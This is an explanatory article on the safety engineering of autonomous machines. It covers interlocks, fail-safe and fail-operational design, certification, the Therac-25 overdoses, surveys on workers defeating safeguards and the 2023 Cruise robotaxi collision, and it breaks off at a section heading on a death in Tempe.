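# Safeguards, interlocks and certification for autonomous machines that act on people

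## What are interlocks, operating limits and certification, and what does autonomy change?

Machine safety is the branch of engineering that tries to stop machines from injuring people. Engineers work out how a machine could hurt someone, change it or fence it off until the remaining danger is low enough to accept, and then convince somebody else, sometimes a public authority, that they have done so. These methods were developed for factory presses, lifts, aircraft and reactors, and in some fields they have worked very well. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At that rate, someone who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

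An autonomous machine carries out its task without a person directing each movement, which makes some of the older safety methods harder to apply. We can see which ones by starting with a machine simple enough that they all work, such as a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The arm lifts castings out of a press and is surrounded by a fence with one gate.

### The arm, the fence and the gate

Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a condition or action of the machine that can lead to it. The swinging arm and the heavy casting in its gripper are both hazards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. These definitions follow *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic design standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

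In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, the probability of harm depends on how often people come near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can get out of the way. Suppose a technician enters the cell 1,000 times a year, the arm moves unexpectedly during one entry in 10,000, and the technician fails to jump clear half the time. If the factors simply multiply, that gives 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.05 injuries a year, or one every twenty years. An interlock on the gate works on the 1 in 10,000. A slower arm works on the one half. (These figures are made up, and designers often lack real ones. The ISO drafters concede that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible.)

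Whether one injury in twenty years is acceptable depends on whether it is a bruise or a crushed skull. It also depends on the tolerable risk, which is the engineers' term for the risk society will accept from that kind of machine in that setting.

A safety function is meant to prevent or end a specific hazard. For the arm, it might be "when the gate opens, stop the arm". This function depends on the gate switch, the wiring, the control logic and the brakes, and a fault in any of them can make it fail. Standards define four levels of required reliability for safety functions, called safety integrity levels.

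An interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks a hazardous action unless stated conditions hold. The European Union regulates interlocks through *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. It requires the interlock on a gate like this one to keep the arm from starting until the gate is shut, and to send a stop command whenever the gate is no longer shut. If someone could reach the arm before it stopped moving, the gate also needs a lock that holds until the danger has passed. A missing or broken part must leave the arm stopped or unable to start. This makes the design fail-safe, meaning that a fault brings the machine to its safe state. For gates with such a lock, the ISO draft adds that closing and locking the gate must not by itself start the arm, presumably because someone may still be inside.

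An operating limit is a bound on what the machine may do, such as a maximum speed or force, or a region the arm may not leave. Engineers use "the limits of the machine" differently, to mean the conditions the designer has assumed, including who will use the machine, in what space, at what temperatures and for how many years. The arm's controller can enforce a speed limit, but it takes a barrier such as a fence to enforce the assumption that only trained adults come near the arm.

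A safe state is one the machine can enter and remain in without causing harm. For the arm, that means standing still with the brakes on and the casting held in the gripper. Cutting all the power might not achieve this, because the gripper could open and drop the casting on someone. The Machinery Regulation has a specific rule against machines dropping what they hold.

### Design, guard, warn

Both the European Union regulation and the ISO drafts set the order in which designers must apply these measures. They must first remove the hazard by design or reduce it as far as possible, then guard against what is left, and then tell users about whatever the guards don't cover.

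Design is the only stage that can remove a hazard altogether. If the castings could slide down a chute to the next machine, for example, there would be no arm to fence. If the arm is needed, the designer can make it lighter, weaker or slower. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving the speed cuts the energy of a blow to a quarter. The guarding stage covers the fence, the gate, the interlock and the red emergency stop button, which the regulation allows only as a backup to other safeguards. Signs, manuals, training and protective clothing come last.

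The ISO standard gives a practical reason for the order. Measures built into the machine tend to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The standard also calls for designers to consider what would tempt people to bypass a guard, for instance that it slows production or gets in the way of a job.

A death in July 1984 illustrates this. *Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, describes a die-cast operator with fifteen years' experience who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He walked into the reach of a running hydraulic robot, presumably to clear scrap metal off the floor, although his instructors and fellow workers had warned him against it. A safety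 rail with an interlocked entry point surrounded two sides of the robot's working area, but he apparently went over, through or around the rail instead of using the entry point. According to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, co-workers had seen him go in before. One of them found him pinned between the back of the robot and a safety pole, and he died five days later. Once he was past the rail, only training and warnings protected him, and those measures come last in the order.

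### Verification, validation and certification

Neither account suggests that the interlock was faulty. It guarded an entrance he didn't use, which illustrates a distinction that engineers insist on.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the fenced arm to stop within half a second of the gate opening. An engineer opens the gate a hundred times and measures the stopping time, and the arm passes every time. Validation means checking that a system which meets its specification does what its users and the public need. They need the arm not to hit anyone, so the system fails validation if the fence has a hole in it, however good the stopping times are. An arm that takes 0.7 seconds to stop fails verification, but if the gate is four metres away, nobody could reach the arm in time to be hurt, so the specification was stricter than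 it needed to be.

Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets stated requirements. It doesn't guarantee that a machine has the right interlocks and operating limits where it is used, partly because the certificate covers a particular product. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the maker of the robot and another for whoever installs it in a workplace, as Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* explains. So a factory can buy a certified arm and install it in a cell that nobody has assessed. A certificate can also stop being valid when the machine is changed. Suppose the factory later fits a longer tool that reaches past the fence, and has to add new guards and rewire the safety controls. If the original maker had not planned for that change, the factory becomes the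 manufacturer under European law and must have the altered machine assessed again, or assess it itself where the rules allow. A safe cell may also have no certificate because nobody applied for one.

### Who takes part in an approval

The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the safeguards, compiles the technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. By drawing up that declaration, it takes responsibility for the machine's compliance. It also carries out the conformity assessment itself for any machine outside a special list in the European Union regulation. The CE mark on such a machine is therefore the manufacturer's own statement and not a certificate in the sense used above, though people often assume it is one.

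Standards bodies turn broad legal duties into distances, test methods and numbers. ISO sorts its machine standards into three layers. Type A sets out principles for all machines, type B covers one aspect or one kind of safeguard, and type C covers a particular machine and takes precedence where the standards conflict. If a machine conforms to a standard that the EU has formally recognised, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives the committees that write the standards a good deal of power, and they don't always agree. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the consultancy IBF Solutions, reports that the second draft of the new edition failed its vote in late 2025 and that a third appeared in August 2026.

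One of the objections came from the French labour ministry, which complained that designers could use the new text's defined term "tolerable risk" to cut short the risk reduction that the regulation demands. The regulation leans towards reducing risk for as long as that is possible, while the definition leans towards stopping once the risk is tolerable. The third draft kept the disputed diagram unchanged.

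Independent assessors check machines that pose higher risks. In the EU these are "notified bodies", organisations that a member state has authorised to assess other people's machines. Their assessors must not have designed, sold, installed or maintained the machines they assess, and must not sell consultancy that compromises their independence. Their pay must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results, though the body still charges the manufacturer a fee.

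The regulator's role varies between industries. For machinery, European authorities supervise the notified bodies, police the market and can force dangerous products off it, but they don't approve each model beforehand. For airliners, a public authority itself decides whether to approve each model.

### What autonomy changes

The fenced arm already runs through its cycle without anyone directing it. The same arm could be put on wheels and sent around the factory to fetch castings, with a camera and a trained neural network to detect people. Most of the definitions would still apply, but three of the conditions they relied on would no longer hold.

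With autonomy, no operator stands ready as the last barrier. Somebody can look into the fixed arm's cell before pressing start, and a car driver keeps watch continuously. The levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society, describe how the driver's role disappears. As the National Academies summarise them, at Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must stay engaged; at Level 3 the driver may disengage but must take over on request; and at Level 4 nobody needs to intervene as long as the car stays within predefined conditions.

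The Machinery Regulation takes a similar approach to autonomous mobile machines. A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is inactive, but its own control system must perform the safety functions even while the supervisor is giving orders. The designer therefore can't rely on the supervisor to prevent accidents.

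How much safety is lost without a human controller is debatable. Human controllers lose track of the situation and miss warning signs, and ISO tells designers to treat training and skill as less reliable than proven technical measures. But people are good at coping with situations that nobody specified in advance, and autonomous machines encounter more of those.

The surroundings of an autonomous machine working outside a fence cannot be listed in advance. The ISO method first sets the limits of the machine, then identifies the hazards within them. Inside a fence this is manageable, because the hazards come from an arm, a press, some castings and an occasional technician. The National Academies call a fully mapped and modelled environment like this a "closed world", and one where new objects turn up and behave in new ways an "open world". Makers of autonomous mobile machines in Europe may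 keep the world closed by running the machine in an enclosed zone with guards round the edge, or they may fit sensors that detect people, animals and obstacles. They must do both where the risk assessment calls for it.

When a machine relies on sensors alone, its software has to do much of what a fence would have done. The arm on wheels may hit someone carrying a sheet of metal that hides most of their body, even if every component is working. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs when a system works as intended but can't handle the situation. The machine should slow down and keep its distance whenever it encounters something unfamiliar. To do that, it has to recognise that something is unfamiliar, which the National Academies list among the tasks that are difficult with current learning methods.

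Finally, learned components have no written specification to check against. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. In conventional development, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they reach something they can check line by line. They can barely break down a requirement such as "detect every person within three metres", because nobody can write down what a person looks like in terms of pixels, which is why they trained a network. The network consists of millions or billions of numerical parameters that no one can usefully inspect. The National Academies judge that the established techniques for preventing software faults generally don't fit technologies that are not "specification driven".

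They note that an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, counts as excellent, while safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. Taken literally, these rates differ by a factor of 50 million. The comparison is rough, because an error on one photograph is not the same as a dangerous failure in an hour of operation, and a machine sees each person in many successive frames. But those frames resemble one another, so errors across them are not independent, and repetition alone is unlikely to close a gap of that size.

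The European Union regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes during learning, if they could create a hazard. Makers must also enable software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record their safety decisions. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must undergo independent assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* includes them in a list of six categories, along with vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. A conventional device for detecting people does not need that assessment if its maker follows the relevant standards in full. It seems open to argument whether a network that stops learning before it goes on sale counts as "self-evolving".

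The requirements that assessors should check are also unsettled. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amendment of July 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's general AI law to the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission still has to write them. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper.

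### The machines affected

These changes affect some machines more than others. Collaborative robots share a workspace with people, so limits on their speed and force must provide much of the protection that a fence otherwise would. Aircraft and drones can't simply stop in mid-air when something fails, so they need a way to keep flying. Driverless cars move at speed through uncontrolled surroundings, among people who never agreed to take part, and their developers use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to argue for their release. Medical machines act directly on the patient's body, and some deliver doses that can't be reversed, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s. General-purpose AI agents mostly operate software instead of motors, and they have no fixed task that a designer could use to start listing the hazards.

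## How does an interlock prevent harm, and what happens when it is taken out?

Railways used interlocks long before factories had robots. At a junction, a signalman pulls levers that move the signals and the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or another. If he clears a signal while the points are set the wrong way, two trains can collide. In the mechanical interlockings that British railways began to use in 1843, each lever is connected to a steel bar in a grid called a locking bed. Pulling a lever slides its bar into the path of the bars of all conflicting levers, so those levers can't move. The locking bed physically stops the signalman from setting up a collision that a rule book could only forbid. By 1873 the London and North Western Railway alone had 13,000 of these levers.

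Trapped keys do the same job for a machine that someone has to open. An electric kiln, for example, can have one key that fits both the power switch and the door. The key comes out of the switch only when the power is off, and while it is out a plunger blocks the switch. Once the key has opened the door, the door lock holds the key until the door is shut. For a space big enough to walk into, the gate lock can release a second key, which the technician carries inside. Nobody can lock the gate and restart the machine until she brings it back. This works only if there is no spare key, so the 2024 edition of ISO's standard on interlocks, which introduced detailed requirements for trapped keys, has a clause on copying them.

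### The rules for an interlock circuit

The interlock on the robot cell from the previous section would more likely be a switch on the gate and an electrical circuit. Its designers follow several rules, each addressing a different way the circuit could fail to protect someone.

The interlock should be independent of the controller. If the gate switch only sent a signal to the program that moves the arm, a bug that made the arm move wrongly might also make it ignore the gate. Designers therefore give the switch its own way to cut power to the motors. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, neither faults nor logic errors in a control system may lead to a hazardous situation. Interlocks can still use software, as most railway interlockings have since the late 1980s, but the railway software runs on special-purpose hardware, and engineers make it hard to alter.

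Loss of power should lead to a stop. Current has to flow through the closed gate switch for the arm to keep running, so a cut wire or a dead power supply has the same effect as an open gate. Springs can then apply the brakes. The return of power is dangerous too, and the regulation forbids the machine to start unexpectedly when the supply comes back. (For some machines stopping is itself harmful, and they need a different answer, which the next section takes up.)

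An interlock's two channels should check each other, because a switch contact can weld itself shut and make the circuit behave as though the gate were always closed. With two switches on separate circuits, either one can stop the arm, and a monitor compares them. If only one opens, the monitor blocks any restart until someone repairs the other. Without the comparison, the first weld would go unnoticed and a second would leave no protection. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose two channels have different designs to guard against common-cause failure, where one cause disables both.

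The comparison can fail when several gates share one monitor. If gate A has a welded contact, the two channels no longer match when someone opens that gate, and the monitor locks the arm out. Then someone opens and closes gate B, which has working switches. Both channels open and close together, so the monitor clears the fault even though gate A's contact is still welded. Engineers call this fault masking, and the 2024 ISO standard includes a procedure for evaluating it.

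A stop should last until somebody deliberately resets it. When a worker hits the emergency stop button, the regulation requires the stop command to hold until someone releases the button. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart. Whoever presses start must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the controls must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them enough time to get out. A machine in automatic mode may restart on its own only if that creates no hazard.

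Finally, the regulation requires that guards and protective devices "not be easy to by-pass". This is the hardest rule to satisfy, because the designer has to stop people who know the machine well and have a reason to bypass the interlock.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

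The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area and the electrons went straight into the patient. For deeper tumours, the beam hit a target that turned it into X-rays, which then passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each mode. The main hazard was that the high-current beam would reach someone with no target or filter in the way.

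AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, could also do both kinds of treatment. Its designers had added a computer to a machine that already worked without one, and they kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 to rely on the computer from the outset and left out some of that hardware. The software both positioned the turntable and checked its position. One programmer had written it over several years, and AECL had reused routines from the earlier machines.

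A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The estimates for the six overdoses are rough because nobody could measure the doses at the time.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her arm and shoulder |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer; would otherwise have needed a new hip |
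| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysed; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of complications in April |

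In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. By then the machine had begun setting its bending magnets for the X-ray beam, which took about eight seconds. The program checked for corrections only until the first magnet was set. If she finished her correction after that but before the eight seconds were up, it changed the screen but not the beam. Another part of the program, running at the same time, detected the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. This left the beam at X-ray strength with no target or filter in front of it.

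This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of activities that run at the same time. Slow typists never triggered it. After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to retrace what she had done, and practised until he could type fast enough to produce the error at will.

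The January 1987 overdose at Yakima came from a different fault. During set-up, the program ran one routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had put the turntable in a third position, used for lining up the patient with a light, and gave the "set" command just as the counter rolled over. The full beam came on with no target in place. The skipped check was itself a software interlock. AECL fixed the fault by having the program store a fixed nonzero number instead of counting.

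The operators had little chance of noticing any of this. The beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading. In the March accident at Tyler, the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. The machine then "paused", which let the operator continue by pressing P for "proceed", up to five times. A more serious fault would have caused a "suspend", which needed a full reset. Pressing P was reasonable, given that a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, none of which had meant an overdose. When the operator pressed it, the Tyler patient was getting up from the table to find help, but the operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

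### The same fault with the interlocks in place

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, used a Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, he found that certain ways of editing the screen blew the fuses, and that the cause was the same software fault that had killed two people there. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

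Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment, though Leveson and Turner report the match only for the Tyler fault, not the Yakima one. The comparison also shows that good interlocks can hide software bugs. Because nobody got hurt, nobody looked for the bug, and the software seemed to have a clean record, even though much of that record was due to the hardware that AECL left off the next machine.

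AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it and gives each event a probability. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained from the analysis. They counted only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, and justified neither figure. These probabilities are hard to reconcile with two overdoses at one hospital in three weeks.

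Another figure, which AECL gave to hospitals, did more direct harm. AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty turntable switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and said its repair had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that, because of the claimed improvement, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

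People outside AECL had already asked for a hardware interlock. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment. AECL did not fit the sensor, but it cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three. Four of the six overdoses came afterwards. An interlock on turntable position should have blocked the 1987 beam at Yakima. It might not have been enough at Tyler, where the turntable was in a legitimate position for the wrong beam. Preventing that required a device that checked the turntable position against the beam, or one that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

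As an immediate remedy after the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The final plan of July 1987 added a hardware circuit to shut the beam down after one pulse, a turntable sensor, and an interlock to ensure the target and filter were in place for X-rays. Under the plan, every dose-related interruption would suspend treatment. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. That confidence was possible because an interlock can prevent harm from a bug that nobody has found.

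### What has changed since

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) revisited the causes of the accidents thirty years later and found that most of them were still common. Companies still replace hardware interlocks with software, and where they keep the hardware, software often controls it. Many still assume that software with a long record on one machine will be safe on another. Logging has improved so much that the difficulty now is spotting a dangerous trend in all the data. Leveson thought the FDA's first response to the accidents was impressive but its later regulation of medical software was weak.

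She also argues that coding errors like the Therac-25's are unusual, and that in almost all software-related accidents the program did what its specification required but the specification was wrong. If she is right, better programming alone would prevent few of these accidents. A hardware interlock can help whether the fault is in the code or the specification, but only if somebody has thought of the hazard and built the interlock to guard against it.

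Her attack on probability estimates is more debatable. In every software accident she has investigated or read about, she writes, someone had used a risk assessment to show that the accident couldn't happen. But that sample includes only accidents, so it doesn't show how many systems with similar assessments never failed. Her counterexample is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and doesn't allow predicted probabilities. The navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average before the programme began, and had lost none from the programme in the 54 years since. That record is impressive, but it belongs to the programme as a whole and doesn't show how much the ban on probabilities contributed.

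### Why people defeat interlocks

AECL's engineers left interlocks out at the design stage. Leveson and Turner describe a wider trend of companies deciding that hardware backups weren't worth the expense, or trusting software more. Workers also take interlocks out later, and the best figures on this come from Germany. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth report in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006) that the experts estimated workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily defeated another 23%.

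The German accident insurers repeated the survey with 839 respondents between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* estimates that safeguards are defeated on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. Most respondents thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade, but it is not clear that it had, since the estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6%. The earlier survey counted devices rather than machines, so the two are not exactly comparable, and both relied on experts' impressions. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the later survey, puts the toll at roughly 10,000 injuries a year.

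People usually defeat an interlock to do a job that it prevents. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). For example, someone trying to find out why a robot arm keeps dropping castings has to watch it move, but the arm stops whenever he opens the gate to look. Lüken and colleagues found machines on which some kinds of work were impossible without defeating a safeguard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) points out that the problem is not limited to old equipment. Operators also rated the danger of a defeated safeguard much lower than inspectors did.

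Interlocked gates and other movable guards are the safeguards that workers defeat most often. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers defeated them frequently or permanently, against 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Half of the respondents recalled a case where a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Of respondents from those companies, 36.8% reported an accident from a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9% from companies where managers didn't tolerate the practice. Some of that gap may come from respondents who knew more about what went on. A fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard. Several said that machines had arrived with a substitute actuator, a spare for the part on the gate that operates the switch, so that the machine would run with the gate open.

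The most direct remedy is to give people a safe way to do the work. The Machinery Regulation allows a machine to run with a guard open if the operator selects a special mode. That mode must disable all other modes, permit dangerous movements only under reduced-risk conditions such as low speed and only while the operator holds down a control, and prevent anyone from starting those movements by triggering a sensor.

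The respondents' favourite, chosen by 72.4%, was "intelligent" safeguards, including cameras that can tell a person from a machine. These would interrupt work less often than a gate switch does. But they would rely on far more software to protect the worker from the arm, and somebody would have to show that the software works.

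## What should a machine do when it cannot safely carry on?

Interlocks protect people by stopping a machine or keeping it stopped. That works for the robot arm, which is safe once it stands still. Other machines have no safe state, or can't always reach one.

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. To get a rough idea of how hard it falls, treat it as a rigid pole tipping over about its foot. The top of a uniform pole of length L hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. (A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still land on someone.)

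A driverless car that stops on a motorway is stable, but everyone behind has to avoid it. Suppose a driver approaches at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². She travels 45 metres before braking and another 64 metres while braking. If the car has stopped less than 109 metres beyond a blind bend, she may hit it.

The robot arm is fail-safe, because a fault brings it to its safe state. The walking robot and the car have to be at least partly fail-operational, which means they keep working after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. They may not need to do so for long, because the robot only needs enough power and control to kneel, and the car to reach the hard shoulder. An airliner over an ocean may have to keep flying for hours after a fault.

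Emergency stops involve the same choice. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts it. A category 0 stop would make a walking robot fall. A category 1 stop could let it crouch first, but crouching depends on the same motors and software whose behaviour may have led someone to press the button. Standards for humanoid robots have to address this problem, as a later section explains.

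### Four ways to respond to a fault

The simplest option is to stop. This assumes that the machine can still stop and that the place where it stops is safe. A live traffic lane or a level crossing is not a safe place to stop.

A machine can also continue with reduced function, for example by driving more slowly. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, described a scale of five "degraded states" in a filing to California's regulators (Cruise, 2024). With the mildest faults, a car could finish its shift. With somewhat worse ones, it finished its trip under tighter limits and drove back for repair. With more serious faults, it pulled over, or a backup system slowed it down while steering away from places like intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. Such a scale helps only if the car can detect what it has lost, so it doesn't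 help when every component is working but the software has misread the scene.

A machine that switches to a redundant part, such as a second computer or steering motor, can keep working at full performance. This assumes that whatever disabled the first part did not also disable the second. That assumption fails if both parts share a power supply or a software bug.

Finally, the machine can hand control to a person, who has to be available, notice the request and understand the situation in time. Designers often combine these options. For example, a car may ask its driver to take over, then use backup parts to pull over if nobody responds.

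### The mitigated risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't continue, UN Regulation No. 185 requires it to reach a stable, lower-risk state, which the regulation calls a "mitigated risk condition". SAE International's older term is "minimal risk condition". Under SAE's definition, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), this condition applies when a trip "cannot or should not be completed" and is meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

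A "minimal risk condition" is not necessarily the state with the lowest possible risk. BSI, the British standards body, originally defined it in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Five months later BSI changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also stresses that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

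BSI's examples of events that trigger the process are a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, a driver who ignores a request to take over, and departure from the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself). The system then chooses a manoeuvre. The standard from ISO (2024) has two basic types, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the shoulder, with rules for choosing between them and for switching from one to the other during the manoeuvre. The vehicle slows to a standstill and stays there until someone drives it manually or recovers it. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text from the UN body that oversees vehicle regulations, says the parking brake should be on, and perhaps the hazard lights. It would allow a stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway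 or in a parking spot.

The UN requirements specify when a vehicle must do this, but not how it gets there or exactly where it ends up. The ISO standard does not cover how to detect the trigger. This leaves manufacturers to solve much of the hardest part, which is working out what has happened.

It is also unclear how safe a stop the rules should demand. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a vehicle can attain, given the limits of its automated system, from the condition it should attain, given the road and the state of its brakes and steering. If a car stops in the lane because its software can't recognise a hard shoulder, it has attained the best condition it could, although a more capable system would have got off the road. SAE's definition follows the first reading, so in effect it sets a lower standard for less capable software.

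### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. An empty Cruise robotaxi in that lane hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. One twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, which would not have happened if it had stayed where it was.

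Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced this second movement to two errors. The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car was struck. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, picked up only the woman's raised leg, sticking out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't treat the spot as a stopping place.

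Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as designed, but it responded to a collision that hadn't happened. The woman's body then resisted the car's motion until the wheel sensors disagreed, which put the car into a degraded state and stopped it. This fairly crude check limited the harm caused by a more sophisticated system's mistake about the collision. Without it, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

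Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software on 950 vehicles, estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so the company was unlikely to discover the problem just by driving. According to the report, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

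Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car stay still until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it, and has waited briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps.

A car that waits blocks traffic and may hold up an ambulance. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. Still, checking whether someone is under the car seems worth blocking the road for a few seconds.

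Existing rules might not single out this kind of failure. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how manufacturers should report failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, says the UN text doesn't require a report under that heading when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or has conflicts on the way. The Cruise car eventually came to a stable stop, so its fallback could count as a success, though the injury would presumably be reportable for other reasons.

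### How long drivers take to regain control

Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This is a good argument for having a person in charge, provided the person is alert. Level 3 cars rely on the driver to take over on request, so their designers need to know how long that takes.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median response time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used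 emergencies, in which people respond faster.

At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and 780 metres in 26. A design based on the average would leave many drivers without enough time. Zhang and colleagues also found that people took over faster if they had already done so in the experiment. Drivers on real roads might go months between requests, so they may well be slower than these volunteers. These times also measure when people start to act, and they may not yet understand what is going on at that point.

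The car therefore needs another fallback for when the driver doesn't respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that having a driver available shouldn't lower the standard. It proposes requiring all systems, with or without an available driver, to aim for a safe, lawful stopping place when they leave their operational design domain.

### The death in Tempe

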